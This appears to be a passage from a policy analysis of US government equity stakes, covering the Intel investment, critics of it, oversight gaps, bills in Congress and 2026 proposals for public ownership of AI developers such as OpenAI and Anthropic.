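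Lincicome calls the taxpayers' gain an illusion, partly because he thinks the government is unlikely to sell its shares. He argues that if it did, private investors would flee too. This overstates the case, because unsold shares are still an asset and the contract's one-year ban on sales has ended. If a government sale would cause the price to collapse, so would the divestment that Lincicome wants Congress to require. His point that Intel accounts for nearly all the profit is stronger. The government's other investments had returned little by August 2026, and several traded below the price it paid.

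### Cato's $268 billion estimate

In the same article, Lincicome reports Cato's estimate that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had risen only as fast as the wider chip industry over the previous year. He accepts that Tan's turnaround explains some of the gap but says that "a good chunk" is a political premium, the extra that investors pay for a company the government favours.

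Subtracting the industry's growth from Intel's does not show how much of the $268 billion came from government backing. That backing may have added billions, but Intel had other reasons to outperform. It had been the worst-performing technology stock of 2024, and a company that has fallen that far can easily beat the average when it recovers. Intel also gained from demand for server processors, which many other chip companies do not sell, and some investors were surely betting on the foundry.

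Lincicome's more direct evidence is that Intel's market value rose by tens of billions of dollars on the day Trump announced the Apple deal. Even this is ambiguous, because orders from Apple would be worth a great deal to Intel however it won them.

When Lincicome wrote, Intel's stock was almost 40% below its June level, which implies a price of roughly $85. By the close on 3 December it had fallen to $63. Intel has about 5 billion shares, so this further drop erased more than $100 billion of its value, and the August estimate is out of date. A new estimate would depend on how far the rest of the industry fell over the same months.

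The worst day was 30 October, when the stock fell 29% after Intel published its fourth-quarter forecast. The government's stake had not changed. Investors were reacting to news about the business, which suggests that much of the August price had rested on hopes for it. The fall fits Lincicome's view that Intel was overpriced, but it doesn't show that politics was the cause.

### A criticism from the left

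Lincicome worries that the government will control too much, but James Tierney, the law professor who doubts that the CHIPS Act allowed the deal, complains that the government controls too little. He says it gave up the conditions on Intel's grants and received shares that it must vote as management wishes. Tierney calls the result "socializing risk while privatizing control and returns", and expects other companies to demand the same terms. He also cites Brian Quinn, another law professor, who told *Wired* that the government could have asked for preferred stock, which can carry protections that help an investor get its money back.

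The objection about "returns" looks weaker now, since the government has gained from Intel's rise like any other shareholder. The claim about risk is also doubtful. A government does not expect a grant back if the recipient meets its conditions, so taking shares in exchange can hardly leave it poorer. Tierney's point about control is much stronger, given the milestones that Commerce gave up.

US Steel shows that the administration is willing to take control when it can. At Intel, its formal rights are weak, and its informal power can leave little public record. Both critics could object to that combination. Tierney would prefer a public investment body with open rules, and cites the state funds of Norway and Singapore, which have a basis in law. Lincicome wants the government to stop owning companies.

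### Who keeps watch?

Washington faced more oversight the last time it held company shares on this scale. In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion rescue fund for the financial crisis. It came with a special inspector general who reported every quarter, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal spending for Congress. Even so, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what companies did with the money.

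Roytburg reports that the new portfolio has no equivalent. Commerce, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Development Finance Corporation (a federal investment bank) each hold some of the stakes, and nobody publishes a combined account. Of the four, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares, and Congress designed that authority for projects in developing countries. Intel has to disclose its contract in public filings because its shares trade publicly, but Vulcan Elements and xLight are private companies and make no such filings.

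Lincicome adds that the 2009 rescues of General Motors and Chrysler responded to a real emergency, had an end date and forced the companies to restructure. The government still lost $10.5 billion on General Motors and $1.3 billion on Chrysler, by Lincicome's count. More supervision did not guarantee a better investment, but it let Congress and the public follow what was happening.

The Intel gain is also missing from the federal budget. Budget rules count a purchase of shares as money spent, much like a grant, and make very little provision for returns, according to research by William Henagan of the Council on Foreign Relations. No budget document showed the increase when the stake was worth $42 billion in July 2026, or the fall to $24 billion in November. A sale would bring in cash, but until then Congress can't use the budget to judge whether the government should hold or sell the shares.

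### Bills in Congress

Congress has so far been reluctant to approve the practice. Early in Trump's second term, the White House asked for language in the 2026 defence bill that would let the Pentagon take stakes, but Congress left it out, according to Lawfare. The request suggests that the administration doubted it already had the power, but the Pentagon bought stakes anyway. Competitors of a company in which the Pentagon has a financial interest may be able to sue, according to Lawfare.

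In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried again with a bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The bill would give the Office of Strategic Capital an account for buying shares, with an initial $250 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). The office could spend the money only on critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026) adds that the committee wants an oversight board and regular briefings.

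A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, takes a similar approach. The government could buy shares only if a company could not raise private money on reasonable terms. It would have to keep its total holding below 15% and sell the shares when commercially feasible. Taylor-Kale, the former Pentagon official, had urged Congress to set such rules when renewing the Act, which is due by 30 September 2026.

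These limits would address several complaints about the Intel purchase, especially the lack of any plan to sell. But both bills concern defence funds. Commerce holds the Intel shares and bases its claim to them on the CHIPS Act, so the new rules would probably not cover the largest stake.

Opponents reject rules of this sort because they think the rules would make the practice normal. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that limits and reporting requirements make "a dangerous policy more permanent". The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, says the Senate's safeguards would merely set "limits on the number and amounts of bad ideas". In October Cato launched a project on how to unwind the stakes (*Restoring Free Enterprise*, 2026). Lincicome wants Congress to set firm terms for selling them.

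On 10 November, while the House and Senate committees were still negotiating the final defence bill, a coalition including the free-market R Street Institute and the progressive group Demand Progress asked them to drop the ownership provisions. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026), raises a problem that an oversight board might not solve. If the Pentagon owns part of a supplier and then asks for more money to buy that supplier's products, Congress will have to work out whether the military needs them or the Pentagon is protecting its investment.

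## Is the Intel stake a model for owning part of AI companies?

In June 2026 the argument over federal shareholdings spread from chip and minerals companies to those that build AI models. Within five weeks Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were all promoting some form of public ownership. Their plans differ in how much the government would own, how it would get the shares and what it would do with them.

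### Sanders, Trump and Altman

Sanders announced his plan in the *New York Times* on 1 June and introduced a bill on 18 June. Large AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax, in stock, into a new federal fund. A summary of the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold for the tax at $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company with other large businesses, such as Google, would have to split them from its AI business.

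American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that the companies would have to create new shares for the fund. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, leaving its existing owners with half the company. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list that Congress supplies. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose representatives for each company's board. Those representatives would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety and the commission's other goals, even when those goals conflicted with the company's financial interests.

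Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual payout could give every American more than $1,000. Those payments would use almost all of the payout, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. Little would remain for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions, unless the companies kept growing.

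Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bill had no official cosponsors, and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

On 5 June, Trump told reporters about "concepts" in which the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies", and said he had spoken to "all of them", as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. He wanted companies to hand over shares voluntarily, but named no percentage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured putting the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

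Altman had pitched a government stake to the administration in early 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund". On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts the stake's value at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman reportedly wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. The talks were at an early stage, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join.

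Anthropic had already stayed out of the June discussions. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described the company as "sitting it out", which is hard to reconcile with Trump's remark that he had spoken to everyone. Anthropic does not seem to oppose government stakes in principle, because the summary of Sanders's bill quotes its proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". The government seems to have reached no agreement with OpenAI or any of its rivals by early December.

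### How Intel comes into it

Trump cites Intel as proof that the government can take stakes in companies and make money. On 5 June he pointed to the Intel deal and said he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). A month later Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the government took its stake. By 3 December the rise was about 150%. Even the larger gain is weak evidence of how a stake in OpenAI would perform, since Intel was cheap when the government bought and OpenAI is not.

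Others treat the deal as a template. Tom's Hardware writes that the administration has "already run this playbook on chipmakers". *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, July 2026) cites Intel among the signs that the nationalisation of AI "has already begun". But Kalash's definition of nationalisation includes subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, so it would also count most US arms makers as having been nationalised long ago. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June essay in the Cairo Review, calls the Intel stake "an interesting precedent" but devotes far more space to ways of controlling AI developers without owning them.

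The political use of the precedent is more persuasive. In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Cato Institute's reply to the senator, DeHaven (2026) argues that Republicans who let Trump buy into private companies cannot convincingly object when Sanders wants to do the same. DeHaven never names Intel, but begins the list of stakes that Democrats could cite with "semiconductors".

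Sanders and Altman both had the idea before the Intel deal. Sanders had tried to require equity stakes from chipmakers in 2022, and Altman made his pitch months before the government bought any of Intel. If the deal mattered, it did so by making the idea more awkward to oppose. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, still opposed it. He called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" that AI executives had brought on themselves, and warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". He feared that a government that owned AI would use it for surveillance and to "curate reality".

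Sanders's announcement mentions the Norway and Alaska funds but not Intel. DeHaven objects that those funds came from oil and minerals that the governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI companies also built their products from a public resource, humanity's accumulated writing and knowledge. This is a reasonable argument for sharing the proceeds, but it doesn't show that the US Treasury should get them. Much of the writing came from people in other countries, who would receive nothing.

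### Intel and the AI developers compared

| Feature | Intel, August 2025 | Leading AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial need | Large losses, with grant payments on hold | Large costs, but easier access to private money |
| Unpaid grants to exchange | $8.9 billion | Nothing comparable |
| Danger of exit | Could stop developing new processes and buy from TSMC | OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fall back on |
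| Foreign dependence | Most leading-edge chips come from Taiwan | The leading models are American, but run largely on Taiwanese-made chips |
| Domestic rivals | No other American maker of leading-edge processors | Several, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI |
| Legal authority | A disputed reading of the CHIPS Act | Probably a new act of Congress |

The first row is the most debatable. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), Rebecca Patterson calls OpenAI "a completely different ball of wax" from Intel because it has plenty of access to capital. Her co-host, Sebastian Mallaby, replies that OpenAI is losing money and may not be in such good shape. Both can be right for now, since a company can lose a lot of money as long as investors keep supplying it.

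The lack of unpaid grants is an important difference from the Intel deal. The government has no withheld money to offer OpenAI, but it does have power over what OpenAI may sell. In late June, OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, and Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and news of OpenAI's offer came two days later.

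An investor in both companies told Axios that OpenAI's proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour, though the timing does not prove that OpenAI was offering shares for easier treatment. If the investor is right, the nearest precedent is Nvidia and AMD's agreement to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences, rather than the Intel stake. If the government took shares in exchange for permission to release a model, it would be selling a safety decision.

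A gift of shares from a willing company would avoid some but not all of the legal problems. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for stakes in AI companies, and Axios expected a deal to require an act of Congress. Even if a department could accept the shares, paying the proceeds to households would need an appropriation, because the Constitution bars spending Treasury money without one.

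### Which of Thompson's premises hold?

Ben Thompson's defence of the Intel purchase started from the premise that the country cannot do without Intel's product. The same may well be true of AI models. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying service, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

His other premises mostly do not hold for AI companies. Thompson worried about dependence on Taiwan, but a stake in OpenAI would not change where the chips its models need are made. He thought Intel might leave advanced manufacturing for easier profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost no business left if they stopped developing models. He also thought no newcomer could replace Intel, but Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, now competes with OpenAI for the best model in the world. Customers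 can also switch between AI models much more easily than a phone maker can redesign a chip for another factory, so they need less assurance that any one developer will survive.

A financial collapse would make the AI companies' situation more like Intel's. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who is not the senator, proposed a response to one in August 2026. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that the two companies may never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and compete with free ones from China. Under the proposal, if investors gave up, the government would take over both companies, run their research like national laboratories and manage their computing like a public utility.

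Schneier and Sanders do not mention Intel, but their reasoning is closer to Thompson's than to Trump's or Altman's, because it concerns something valuable that the market might stop funding. It also has a weakness that Thompson's lacks. They describe the best models as "basically commodities", with open competitors only months behind. If that is right, the public would lose much less if OpenAI failed than if Intel stopped making leading-edge chips. Their case would be stronger if both companies failed at once and their research teams broke up, especially if the remaining alternatives were Chinese.

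Lincicome's worry about rivals without government backing applies more strongly to AI, where several American developers compete directly. Altman's plan for every developer to give 5% would avoid this, but would make the government part-owner of the whole industry. American Action Forum points out that federal law generally bars anyone from serving on the boards of two competing companies. Sanders's bill would put representatives with identical goals on all the boards but forbid the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, a ban that seems hard to enforce. The danger of coordination is much smaller with shares that carry no votes or board seats.

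### Profits, supply and control

People may support a government stake because they want a share of the profits, a secure supply of AI for the state, or control over dangerous technology. A stake that achieves one of these goals may not help with the others.

The government needs no votes to share profits with the public, but it does need a large holding. If OpenAI's $42.6 billion went into a fund that paid out 5% a year, each American would get about $6 a year. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% of its shares, the payment would be roughly $100. Taxes would be a simpler way to raise such sums. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM.", and others have suggested a levy on AI companies' income or on the tokens (pieces of text) that their models process.

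One advantage of shares over a tax on profits is that they have value even when a company makes no profit, as long as investors expect profits later. But a loss-making company is unlikely to pay dividends, so a fund that promises cash every year would have to sell shares. That would be hard to reconcile with a bill that fixes the government's holding at half. Sanders's office claims that if the companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would not lose money it had spent, but the fund and its payments would shrink.

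Contract terms matter more than ownership for a secure supply. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was over who decides how the government may use the models, not over whether Anthropic would stay in business, which nobody doubted. A passive shareholder has no say in how a company's products may be used.

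The Intel model seems least useful when the aim is control. The government delayed one company's model in June and restricted another's, though it owned no part of either. The Cairo Review describes an executive order from the same month that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The essay concludes that the main contest is "no longer ownership but authority". These powers were improvised, and The Cairo Review expects the confusion over Anthropic's models to bring demands for clearer rules, but a minority shareholding would not supply those rules.

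### What would a tenth of Anthropic decide?

Owning shares in a company can bring little control over it, as Anthropic's share structure shows. The company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) describes an arrangement that leaves public shareholders with almost no power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. The seven founders, through a company they own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else.

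If the government held 10% of Anthropic's ordinary shares, and these all had equal votes, it would have about 5% of the total vote. A 5% holding would give it about 2.5%. The founders could outvote it even if it bought every ordinary share, because it would still have only 49.9% of the vote. On the passive terms that the government accepted at Intel, it would normally have to vote with the board anyway. The stake would therefore give it a claim on Anthropic's value, but not control of the company.

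A small holding could gain influence later, because the founders lose control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and the company can amend the trust's powers. But a government worried about a model due for release next month could not realistically wait for founders to leave.

A golden share like the one in US Steel would be quite different, because it could give the government a veto even if the share had no financial value. The veto could cover the release of a model, the transfer of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another country, or the sale of the company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether officials would seek a golden share in AI companies. The government would have to persuade Anthropic to create one or find a way to force it to, as it did with US Steel. A veto could stop Anthropic from releasing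 a model, but it could not make the company do more safety research or accept the military uses that it refused.

Sanders's bill goes much further. American Action Forum reads it as applying to every class of shares and overriding company rules on issuing new ones. It is uncertain how this would work for a single share with 50.1% of the votes. If the founders kept that share intact, the fund's half of the ordinary shares would carry only about 25% of the votes. If the fund received equal power in every class, it would have half the votes, enough to block a proposal but not to pass its own. The bill would also give the government board representatives and so a direct part in management, which it would not get from 5% of OpenAI or 10% of Intel.

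### Regulator, customer and shareholder

The federal government already regulates AI companies, investigates them and buys from them. DeHaven compares adding a shareholding to letting the referees in a final own part of the teams. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. A regulator that delayed a model could cut the value of the government's own investment by billions of dollars, and a department choosing between two AI suppliers would have a reason to prefer the one the government partly owned.

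Some of this conflict exists already. The government collects taxes on company profits, and an administration that wants the United States to lead in AI has political reasons to approve new models quickly. Ownership would strengthen these incentives and tie them to particular companies. Axios observes that a financial interest in the companies' growth would fit with Trump's preference for light regulation.

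Supporters reply that regulation leaves the public without a share of the wealth or a voice in how companies use their power. A shareholder with enough votes can oppose a decision that no rule covers, which a regulator usually can't do. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and would reserve one of the seven seats on the commission for an expert in AI safety. Kalash argues more modestly that a small public stake could help AI companies regain trust, but warns that they might use it to buy "political indulgence".

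Kalash would put the shares in a fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and would cap or suspend the fund's votes. Contracts would stay open to competition, and the companies would get no exemption from safety, liability or antitrust law. These are sensible protections, and the Intel stake has few of them, since the department that holds the shares also administers Intel's subsidies and controls its export licences. But they would leave the public with a share of the profits and little influence. Sanders's bill would give the public real influence, but with a serious conflict of interest.

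Even a fund without voting rights would not remove the conflict entirely. If Americans came to expect $1,000 a year from AI companies, a safety rule that lowered those companies' value would also cut the payments. Voters would then have an interest in AI similar to the one Alaskans have in oil, and might oppose the restraint that Sanders wants the fund to make possible.

Thompson saw the expectation of a rescue as a benefit of the Intel stake. Kalash wants terms that rule out an automatic rescue, so that taxpayers do not cover private investors' losses. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies. A future Congress could still pay for a bailout with other money, and it would be under more pressure to do so if millions of households were receiving cheques from the company in trouble.
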